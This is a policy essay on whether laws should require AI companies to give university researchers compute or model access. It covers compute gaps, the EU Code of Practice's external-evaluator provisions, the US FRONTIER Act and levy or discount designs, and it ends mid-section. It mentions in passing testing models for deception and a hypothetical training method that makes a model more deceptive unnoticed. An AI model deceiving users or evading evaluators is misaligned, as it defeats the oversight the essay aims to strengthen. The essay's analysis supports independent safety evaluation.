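# Mandated compute access and independent academic AI safety research

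## Why universities lack compute and model access

Mandated compute access is a proposed policy under which a law, called a compute mandate, would require AI companies to give university researchers computing power, or the use of company models, free or below market price. Companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Academics could check those systems for dangers or find ways to make them safer, but they have far less computing power and can examine the companies' models only on the companies' terms. Universities lack more than one resource, and whether a mandate would correct this imbalance depends on exactly what they lack.

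### Compute and how researchers buy it

Compute is the processing power used to train, run or study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do very many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 has become the usual standard for comparison, and analysts convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) estimated in *$100K or 100 Days* that four A100s, the generation before the H100, would need 18 days to train Pythia-1B, a small language model with a billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). That is 1,728 GPU-hours (4 GPUs × 18 days × 24 hours).

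A university group can get compute in three ways. It can buy and house chips, rent them by the hour from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, or pay to query a model that a company runs on its own machines. These queries are sent over the internet through an application programming interface (API), and prepaid allowances for them are called API credits.

Owning GPUs tends to be cheaper than renting them, which explains a good deal about how academics work. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve an equivalent one from Amazon for five years. If the GPUs ran constantly for those five years, buying would cost less than 60 cents per GPU-hour and renting about $1.85, though the figure for buying may leave out electricity and staff.

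Credits let a researcher query a company's model, but the company keeps the model. A researcher who owns or rents chips can load an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), retrain it and examine its internals.

Which of these a researcher needs depends on the work. Evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do and how it behaves, such as whether it will help plan a cyberattack or how often it deceives its users. An evaluation is independent when the model's developer does not employ, select or censor the people who carry it out. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of it consists of training a model in several different ways and comparing the results, or tracing a behaviour to its causes inside the network.

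Evaluators need access to the particular model in use. Alignment researchers can often use a smaller open-weight model, but they need enough chips to train it repeatedly. Even so, a training method that succeeds on a small model may fail on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), and outside researchers cannot test this without access to one.

### The gap in chips

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The world total had reached the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by May 2026, according to Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

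Industry's lead is even larger in model production. According to United Nations University, industry produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. In 2024 its share was nearly 90%, and Epoch AI identified no notable models from academia, as *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports.

The figures for universities are older. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* appeared in November 2026 but still relies on a survey Khandelwal and colleagues ran in April 2024. They reached 50 academics at 35 institutions through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack channels. Most respondents were PhD students, and the sample is small and probably not very representative. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the common range was one to eight. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster three out of five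 or lower, and one mentioned waiting two or three days for a GPU.

*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) compares Princeton's purchase of 300 H100s with Meta's announcement, in the same week, that it would buy 350,000. Meta's planned purchase was more than 1,100 times as large, even though Princeton was well supplied with chips by academic standards.

Those comparisons are out of date, and the gap has probably widened since. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* gives a doubling time of about five months for the training compute of notable models. If that pace held for the 31 months between the survey and November 2026, the compute used to train a notable model grew roughly seventyfold. Some universities have bought more chips in the meantime, but a typical department is unlikely to have kept up.

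Despite the shortage, academics could still train some models in 2024. Khandelwal and colleagues tested thousands of combinations of efficiency techniques and cut the time to train Pythia-1B on four A100s from 41 days to 18, which was feasible for a well-equipped group. Much larger models remained impractical. The 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, still small by industry standards, would have taken the same four chips 170 days.

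Some evidence also counts against treating compute as the main problem. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that papers whose authors had more compute tended to have more citations and more national funding, but found no strong link between compute and whether the authors worked in universities or companies. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on papers from leading language technology conferences.

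However, both works are based on research that was carried out. A group that drops an experiment because it lacks chips may leave no paper to count, and Khandelwal and colleagues observed that academic groups often opt out of controlled experiments on training for this reason. Citations are also a poor measure of whether outsiders can check a company's claims about its own model. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) frames the concern as one of academic freedom, since scholars may be formally free to study frontier systems but lack the material means to do so.

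### The gap in running models

The 2024 comparisons were mostly about who could train a large model. Since then, running models has also become a major research cost, because researchers now hand much of their work to coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, launch experiments and monitor them with limited supervision.

The best figures on researchers' AI use come from OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put the median researcher's use at just over $600 a day in mid-August, with a researcher at the 90th percentile using more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400 a day, valued at the list prices that outside customers pay, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. The growth rate in the title of Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* comes from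 a trend fitted to the company's data. The heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by the time of the November figures, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

The $2,400 figure measures how much AI a researcher uses, not what that use costs OpenAI, which does not pay list prices to run its own models. "Researcher" here also covers people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Heavy use does not guarantee good work, either. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor research judgment. Still, the median respondent in an OpenAI survey of 101 people would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, which suggests that people who have worked with this much compute value it highly.

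Academics can apply to OpenAI's Researcher Access Program, which supports work on alignment, misuse, robustness and other subjects with up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months. The median OpenAI researcher would use that amount in less than half a day. Spread over 250 working days, it comes to $4 a day, one six-hundredth of what the median OpenAI researcher uses.

A $1,000 award is enough for some studies. If a short query costs one cent (an illustrative price), the award pays for 100,000 queries, enough for a thorough questionnaire-style test of a chatbot. Testing agents is more expensive. If one attempt at a long task costs $10, the award covers only 100 attempts, or ten tasks tried ten times each on one model. That leaves nothing for testing a second model or repeating the work after a mistake. Testing agents matters more each year because companies increasingly build and use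 them.

Companies also offer larger awards, but chiefly to help people do science with AI rather than to test whether models are safe. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* describes credits of up to $20,000 a month for scientific projects, particularly in biology and the life sciences. That is about eight days of median use at OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI promised free ChatGPT accounts to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers at selected institutions, as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside research through 2027, set out in its *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026). The commitment also covers other projects, but even if all $250 million went to those accounts, it would come to $2,500 per person, or roughly one day of median use at OpenAI.

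More money would not buy everything an evaluator needs. Anthropic gives free credits for safety and alignment research, but they don't cover non-public or experimental models. Such models can include the most capable systems. For example, the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came from an internal model. Companies also publish less about the models they do sell. United Nations University reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released large systems without disclosing basics such as the training code, number of parameters, dataset size or length of training.

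Some organisations get deeper access by arrangement with AI companies. According to Hatheway's opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tests some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release and receives compute credits from companies it works with, while organisations without such relationships are often refused. Hatheway does not count the refusals. METR still depends on the companies for its access, because they chose to grant it.

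### Compute, model access or both

A mandate could therefore require companies to provide compute, open their models, or both. The compute could come as GPU-hours on their machines or as money to buy GPU-hours. An evidence submission to the British government's *Future of compute review* already made this distinction. It recommended more computing capacity for academics, especially safety researchers, and listed access to trained models through APIs as an additional measure.

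Compute and model access solve different problems. A university group might want to know whether penalising a model for deceptive answers makes it honest or teaches it to deceive more carefully. To find out, the group has to train many versions of a model under different penalties and examine their internals. It can use an open-weight model for this, but it lacks the GPU-hours. If the group instead wants to check a company's statement that safety training made its newest model less deceptive, it needs access to that model, ideally as it was both before and after the training. More GPU-hours would not give the group either version.

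The duties to provide compute and model access might also fall on different companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the five biggest owners of chips in Epoch AI's figures, and Amazon could supply compute but could not give anyone access to OpenAI's models. Google could provide both compute and access to its own models.

### Four tests for a mandate

Independent safety research needs enough compute, deep enough model access, freedom to choose questions and publish the answers, and continuity over years. These are four separate tests for any scheme, mandatory or voluntary, because a scheme can pass one and fail another. The terms of OpenAI's $1,000 award illustrate what each involves in practice.

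Researchers need enough compute for the whole experiment, including repeats, comparisons and failed runs. Companies also set rate limits, which cap how fast a customer can send queries. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* that a researcher with enough credits may still have to ask for a higher limit before the work is practical.

Access is deep enough when researchers can reach the version of the model, and the parts of it, that their question is about. OpenAI's listed areas of interest include how models work "mechanistically", meaning the internal steps by which they reach an answer. But the credits apply only to its publicly available models through the API, which returns mainly outputs. Many studies need only outputs, but a study of a model's internal steps plainly needs more.

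Researchers' freedom depends on who decides what they study and what happens to their results. OpenAI reviews each proposal for fit with the programme's objectives and research priorities, and refers applicants to its sharing and publication policy. Its usage policies apply to safety researchers as they do to any other customer. This is awkward for researchers who study misuse, because their work consists of trying to provoke the behaviour the policies forbid. If OpenAI suspends a researcher's account by mistake, the researcher can appeal through the help centre.

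Even a generous award may not give researchers continuous access to compute. OpenAI reviews applications for credits once a quarter and takes another four to six weeks to issue them, so an academic who just misses a review may wait more than four months. The credits expire after a year and cannot be extended, although a doctorate lasts several years. A researcher who moves to another university cannot transfer them and has to apply again. If a group's compute runs out halfway through a doctorate, it may lose the student as well as the experiment, because industry readily hires people with these skills. Public schemes such as the US National AI Research Resource also have to decide how long each project may keep its share.

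## What current laws and bills require AI developers to give outsiders

No law in the European Union or the United States appears to require AI companies to give academics compute. The nearest duties are in a European code of practice for the most advanced models and in a US bill, the FRONTIER Act. Both concern outsiders who check a company's models or safety procedures, but neither entitles academics to anything. Another US bill, the CREATE AI Act, would make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a public scheme that places no duty on companies.

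### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Companies must evaluate such models and reduce the risks, but the Act leaves much of the method unspecified. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while others must show this by other means.

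The chapter on safety and security is the relevant part here. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text and a statement by the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting. They assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

Measure 3.5 of the chapter provides for outside testing of models already on the market. Appendix 3.5 provides for outside testing as part of the fuller risk assessment that a company carries out before release, and refers to Appendix 3.4 for the resources testers should have.

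### Free access after release

Under Measure 3.5, a signatory gives "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market. The evaluators also get the model's chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering), where these exist, and the version with the fewest safeguards against the risk in question. This version may be a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

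That last version is especially useful. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, a tester cannot easily tell whether it is unable to answer or only refusing. The tester can find out with a helpful-only model, and can compare the two versions to see how much the safeguards achieve. This comparison would also help the university group that wants to check whether safety training made a model less deceptive, although the version with the fewest safeguards may still have had some of that training.

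Free access could save an evaluator a lot of money. Running 100 long tasks ten times each on both versions, at an illustrative $10 per attempt, would cost $20,000, or twenty times OpenAI's $1,000 research award. The company would in effect be supplying compute, but only for running its own model. Measure 3.5 provides no GPU-hours for training and sets no minimum number of queries.

The company can grant access through an API, on site, on hardware it supplies, or by letting anyone download the parameters. Measure 3.5 does not specifically require access to internal signals, so it may not help researchers who study how the model works internally.

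Companies must publish "suitable criteria for assessing applications", but they write the criteria and judge the applications themselves. They may set different criteria, numbers of evaluators and security rules for each kind of access, so a company could give many evaluators access to its ordinary model and very few access to the helpful-only one. The measure includes no appeal for rejected applicants.

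The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. An evaluator can meet that definition even though the company selected it, so testing under Measure 3.5 is only partly independent.

The definition could also exclude some academics, because a laboratory that relies on a developer's grants might count as financially dependent on that developer. The Code sets no threshold for dependence. Free model access presumably does not make a researcher dependent, since otherwise anyone who used Measure 3.5 would become ineligible.

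### Protection for tests and publications

Signatories agree not to train models on evaluators' inputs or outputs without express permission, since a model's later high score may only mean that it has seen the questions before. They may look at the test results only to assess and reduce systemic risk.

The companies also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. A company could not, for example, sue a researcher or close her account because her results were embarrassing. To be protected, evaluators must not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use findings to threaten anyone, and they must follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

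That procedure may not delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. This is about six weeks, a modest delay by academic standards. A longer delay is allowed only when "exceptionally necessary", for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. The measure does not specify who decides this, so the company would probably make the first judgement. A researcher with an unwelcome result about biological weapons or hacking would be the most likely to face a long wait.

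Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, welcomed the Code's provisions on monitoring after release but asked for robust safe-harbour terms for evaluators in future versions. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from being sued or losing access. Measure 3.5 includes a version of this protection, but only for the evaluators it covers, which excludes researchers who test a model through an ordinary account.

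### Compute and deeper access before release

Appendix 3.4 comes closest to a compute mandate. It requires companies to give evaluation teams "adequate compute budgets", large enough for long tests, several tests at once and repeats. Teams should also have engineering support, partly to find software bugs or refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

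It also calls for more access than Measure 3.5. Where appropriate, teams should be able to see a model's activations (the signals inside the network as it processes a request), gradients (how a change in each parameter would alter the result) and logits (the raw scores used to choose the next word). They should also receive relevant information about training data and past evaluations.

Appendix 3.5 extends these resources to independent external evaluators. A company has to have such evaluators test the model, as well as running its own tests, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one or the company has searched early and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. In the second case, the company can go ahead without one, but it has to take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

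An evaluator with all this would be much better equipped than an academic with API credits, but the compute is for testing one company's model for particular risks. The Code requires every signatory to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Alignment researchers could not use Appendix 3.5 to request compute for training an open-weight model under twenty different penalties for deception. A doctoral student also could not plan several years of work around access that might last four weeks.

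Some academics would also struggle to qualify. Many university groups could meet the Code's indicative qualifications for team members, which include a doctorate or equivalent research experience, a published evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. But external evaluators also need suitable information security and must agree to protect confidential information if their work requires it. People who might reach unreleased model parameters may have to pass background checks. A specialist evaluation firm can spread the cost of these arrangements over many contracts, while a university group might need them for a single paper. Appendix 3.5 also has no counterpart to the 30-day limit on delaying publication.

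### Industry's objections to the drafts

Industry commenters had objected to much of this while the Code was in draft. One commenter argued that giving outside evaluators time, engineering support, compute budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request went far beyond existing norms, under which companies admitted selected assessors on strict security and confidentiality terms. The commenter also asked the drafters to recognise various approaches to outside assessment.

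Another comment opposed the drafts' emphasis on grey-box access (to some of a model's internal signals) and white-box access (to its full internal workings). It suggested that outsiders might instead contribute to a company's own tests, or that companies could pay bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). It also warned against setting qualifications for evaluators before there were good standards for judging them.

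The commenters were probably right about the norms, since outside evaluators have often had only limited access. But limited access makes their tests less rigorous, so existing practice is a weak argument against asking for more. The security concern is more serious, because the more people who can reach a model's parameters, the more ways there are to steal them.

The final text changed less than the commenters wanted. Companies still have to give external evaluators compute budgets, engineering support and time. However, access has to be "adequate" rather than "non-restrictive", and evaluators see internal signals only "as appropriate", after the company has considered the security risks. The Code lists bug bounties as one way to monitor a model after release, and they do not replace external evaluation.

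According to The Decoder, the first draft included a promise of "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the EU's AI Office and suitable third parties, among others. The think tank interface recommended outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search failed to find a qualified assessor. The final text has a similar exemption, and gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search, but it also exempts similarly safe models.

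### How firmly the Code binds companies

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. They must still comply with the AI Act for any model it covers, but they have not promised evaluators the access described in Measure 3.5. A university comparing all the leading models could not rely on the Code for access to every one.

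For the companies that did sign, the requirements depend largely on the word "adequate", which describes the number of evaluators, their access and their compute. The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "adequate". A company that admitted three evaluators and one that admitted fifty could both claim compliance, at least until the AI Office issued guidance or challenged one of them.

To use the exemption for similarly safe models, a company has to compare the new model with a "safe reference model", either one that was on the market before the chapter appeared or one that has been through the full risk assessment. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and relevant dangerous abilities, apart from negligible or immaterial differences. A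 clearly more capable frontier model should therefore not qualify.

The last condition is weaker. It requires that there be no known differences in the models' abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk, but outside evaluators are one way a company learns of such differences. If a new training method made a model more deceptive but not more capable, and the company had not noticed, the exemption could keep out the people most likely to find the problem.

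Measure 3.5 mentions academics only in a list of example methods for monitoring models, which includes supporting scientific study "in collaboration with academia", civil society, regulators or independent researchers. Companies must take the list into account but don't have to use every method on it. Academics can apply as evaluators, but the Code reserves no places for them. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act specifically gives approved researchers a route to data from large online platforms.

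### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). It can also restrict a model's availability and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). An academic whose application a company has refused cannot use these powers.

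The Commission also has few people to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

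It is unclear how many signatories have published the selection criteria that Measure 3.5 requires, or how many evaluators they have admitted under that measure. The requirements for evaluators' independence and competence are also unsettled, so a university cannot be sure what it would need to qualify. The European Commission asked experts to help develop these requirements, and the AI Office later presented a report on the resulting workshop in the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

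Martino Lena argues that access alone will not be enough, because companies still partly define what counts as safe, what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices so that the AI Office can compare them. Academic researchers could face the same problem, because an evaluator who can test a model only for the risks its developer has identified may be unable to check whether those are the right ones.

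Since August, some signatories have promised outsiders more access, though without referring to the Code. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would match this. On 29 September the leaders of both companies, along with those of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed an accord with President Trump that included independent external auditors and a committee to review their findings. These pledges could give some evaluators deeper access than Measure 3.5 does, but they are voluntary and neither promises places to academics.

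### The FRONTIER Act

The US bill would require outside scrutiny by law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that it is a stand-alone version of provisions in a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

The *FRONTIER Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its requirements increase with company size. A "large" developer is one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years. It would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and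 at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also face a more demanding check.

Very large developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's safety framework, governance and monitoring were good enough, and report at least every six months. The company would have to give it unredacted records and access to staff, systems and any other information it reasonably needed. Breaking this rule could cost the company up to $1 million a day.

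This goes further than Measure 3.5 in one respect, because the verifier would also examine risks from models that a company uses internally and has not released. API credits don't give access to those models.

The bill also sets stricter rules for who the examiners can be. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their sources of funding. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to act on its advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on how independent the verifiers were. However, each company would choose, and presumably pay, its own licensed verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to please their clients.

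A verifier's task is narrower than research. It would assess whether a company adequately controls "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A study of how models come to deceive users in ordinary conversation would probably fall outside that task. The bill provides no compute budget for outsiders, including verifiers.

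### Academics under the FRONTIER Act

The bill does not mention academics, universities or researchers. A university could apply for a verifier's licence, since the bill does not restrict applicants to companies, but one with large grants from AI developers might find it hard to prove its independence. Few academic departments would want to monitor a company continuously.

Subcontracting is more realistic. A verifier could pass part of an assessment to an organisation with specialised expertise, such as a university group that can test for biological risks. The group would have to follow the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality as the verifier. Academics might also sit on the expert panels that would advise the Commerce Department on licences, which would give them some influence over who examines the models but no access to the models.

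Confidentiality would seriously hinder a subcontractor that wanted to publish. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days. It could remove trade secrets, details of its safeguards and material that might endanger the public, though officials could ask for a review of redactions that seemed too broad. The bill gives subcontractors no separate right to publish their findings. Measure 3.5 is better for academics in this respect because it protects the evaluator's own publication.

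### What states could still require

The FRONTIER Act would also bar American states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in several areas, including outside evaluation of catastrophic risks. The ban specifically covers requirements to provide access to a model, its parameters, training data or source code for such an evaluation. A state law that required companies to open their models to academics studying those risks would therefore very likely be invalid.

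A state law requiring companies to supply GPU-hours for alignment research might survive the bill's ban, because training an open-weight model in a university does not involve assessing the company that supplied the chips. A court would have to decide how far the ban extended. The bill lets states regulate their own governments' purchases of AI and apply general laws that don't target AI developers.

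In September 2026, California adopted SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up frameworks for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, as Lau and colleagues reported. The federal bill bars new obligations on developers, so it might leave a register of auditors in place but would block a later state law requiring developers to admit those auditors.

### The bill's prospects

As of 9 September, the legislation tracker LegiScan listed no action on the bill since its referral to two House committees on 23 July (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. Senate Republicans blocked attempts in September to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

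Time is also short. The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Three of the FRONTIER Act's six listed sponsors are Democrats, which improves its chances of returning. But according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new majority has not settled on an approach to AI, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel to protect their own committees' authority. A new version of the bill could add a right of access for academics, but its sponsors would have to write one from scratch.

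## Discounts, reserved shares, levies and public purchase

A law that gave academics compute would have to settle who pays for it. A legislature could order companies to sell to academics at a discount, make them reserve part of their capacity, or tax them and spend the proceeds on grants. It could instead buy compute with public money. Even with the same stated value, these designs would give researchers different amounts of usable compute and put different people in charge of it.

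| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the users | Easiest way to comply on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory discount | The company and the researcher | Nobody: anyone eligible who can afford the rest | Raise the list price first |
| Reserved share | The company, in lost sales or research | The company, unless the law names someone else | Supply old chips or off-peak hours |
| Levy | The company, and its customers if it raises prices | A grant-making body | Shrink or relocate the taxed spending |
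| Public purchase | Taxpayers | A public agency or the universities | No duty to evade, but suppliers may overcharge |

### One percent of a compute bill

Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on compute and a law takes 1% of that, or $100 million, for academics. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, this would buy 40 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 4,570 GPUs all year (8,760 hours). If 500 projects shared them equally, each would have about nine GPUs.

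A project with nine GPUs for a year (about 80,000 GPU-hours) would have far more compute than the four GPUs, for days at a time, that Khandelwal and colleagues found typical in 2024. Based on their training times, it could train the small model Pythia-1B about 46 times, or the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model about five times. Training twenty versions of the larger model from scratch would use up the shares of four such projects.

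The number of hours depends heavily on the price, which varies with the chip, the length of the contract and how much spare capacity there is. The same $100 million would buy 54 million hours at $1.85 an hour, the 2024 price of a reserved A100, but only 20 million at $5. Academics would bear the risk of rising prices if a law promised them a sum of money, whereas the companies would bear it if the law promised hours.

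A $10 billion compute bill is also too low an estimate for some leading developers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which lists compute and infrastructure expense of $5.56 billion for the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. At that rate, the company would spend about $22 billion in a year. One percent of that would pay for roughly 10,200 GPUs, or about 20 for each of the 500 projects.

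### What the compute costs the company

The $100 million in the example is the market value of the hours. The company's true cost could be much lower or somewhat higher, depending on what it would otherwise have done with the chips.

Running an otherwise idle chip costs its owner little more than the electricity. If that cost were 20 cents an hour (an illustrative figure), 40 million chip-hours would cost the company $8 million, and it could still report a contribution of $100 million.

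If the company is turning customers away, it could have sold every hour that it gives to an academic, so it loses the full $2.50 for each one, or more if selling a model's answers brings in more than renting out the chip. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. The company also needs chips to develop new models, and Gan infers that, to keep compute for research, it sells less than customers would buy. If so, it values an hour of research more than the revenue from selling that hour, and would put the cost of the 1% above $100 million.

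Much therefore depends on how many chips are idle. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a sample disclosure in which 7% of a company's compute is idle. In principle, such a company could meet a 1% duty without giving up any compute it was using. But some idle compute is free only in short gaps between jobs, and the company holds some back for sudden demand. A small training run can save its progress and resume in the next gap, but a large one probably can't, because it needs many connected chips at once.

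The burden on a company would also change over time. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips, so at first it would have to take compute from existing uses to meet a new duty. After a few years, it could buy 1% more compute and pass the cost on to its customers through higher prices.

### Discounts and credits

A mandatory discount is the least useful of the four designs to most researchers because it helps only those who already have money. Halving a price of $2.50 per GPU-hour would let a group with $20,000 buy 16,000 GPU-hours instead of 8,000. Most academics in the 2024 survey had no cloud budget, so the discount would not help them. Even a 90% discount would leave a $10,000 bill for a $100,000 experiment. Well-funded universities would gain most, and the law would cost the company less if fewer academics could afford the reduced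 price.

The company also sets the price that the discount is taken from. If the list price is $5 but ordinary customers negotiate $2.50, an academic who gets half off the list price pays what everyone else does. To prevent this, a law could tie the discount to the lowest price that comparable customers pay. The American E-Rate programme does something similar for internet service in schools and libraries. Providers may not charge schools and libraries more than similar customers, and the programme then takes 20% to 90% off the bill, though schools and libraries must still pay the rest. Providers are reimbursed for the discount from a fund that telecommunications companies pay into, so the discount gives them no reason to avoid schools.

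Free API credits work like a 100% discount, so a group without cash can use them. However, a company can value the credits at list price, which is more than it costs to answer the queries. It can also count credits that nobody uses. If it issues $100 million in credits and academics spend only 60% of them before they expire, it has supplied $60 million of access at list prices. A law that counted what researchers used, rather than what companies issued, would remove the incentive to let credits expire.

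### Reserved capacity

A reserved share is better for groups with no money, and it guarantees them chips even when cloud companies have sold out. But the company would probably want to choose who uses the share, as it chooses evaluators under Measure 3.5 of the EU Code. Unless the law gave that choice to an outside body, the company's critics might be the last to get access.

If the law counted GPUs, a company could fill the quota with its oldest ones. An A100 has about a third of the peak speed of an H100 in the arithmetic that AI training mostly uses, so 4,570 A100s would do the work of roughly 1,450 H100s. Counting in H100-equivalents would close most of this loophole. But older chips also tend to have less memory and slower connections, so a group that wants to examine a large model may be unable to load it, however many hours it has.

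A company could also comply cheaply by offering academics nights and weekends and reserving the right to interrupt their jobs whenever customers returned. This would suit a student who can leave a training run going overnight, but not one who needs eight GPUs for an hour in the afternoon to find out why a run keeps crashing. Requiring companies to supply part of the share at normal priority would help, though it would displace some paying work.

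It is also unclear which company should reserve the capacity. A developer that rents its chips would have to sublet machines in someone else's data centre, which its contract may not allow. Putting the duty on the cloud companies that own the chips would be simpler.

### Levies

Under a levy, the company meets its obligation by paying a tax, and a public body awards the money as grants, so the company need not know which researchers it is funding. The Health Effects Institute, which the US government and vehicle makers fund together to study air pollution, separates funders from researchers in a similar way. Grant holders could rent compute from any supplier, buy their own chips or pay an engineer, whereas a discount or reserved share provides only compute.

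A levy is the hardest of the three company duties to fake, because the government can check whether it received the money. The tax authority could also work from financial accounts, without learning what each chip was doing. A company might still reduce its bill by booking compute through a foreign subsidiary or classing some of it as another expense. A tax on chips at the point of sale would be harder to avoid. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones asked in 2025 whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research.

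The main weakness of a levy is that it raises money for researchers but does not require companies to sell them access to, for example, an unreleased or helpful-only model. The government might also cut its existing science budget once the levy took effect, leaving researchers no better off. When chips are scarce, universities with grants would bid against the companies that paid the levy.

### Taking safety compute from customers or from research

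Any compute that a company gives up must come out of its own uses. Gan mainly asks which of those uses should shrink, but the model concerns safety work inside a lab and does not cover academics.

In the model, a lab initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research (which builds stronger models), 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. A regulator can order more compute for safety research, taken from customers or from capability research. The regulator wants to make a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, as unlikely as possible. But customers may lose only a set amount of service, and no advance in capability may come more than 12 months late.

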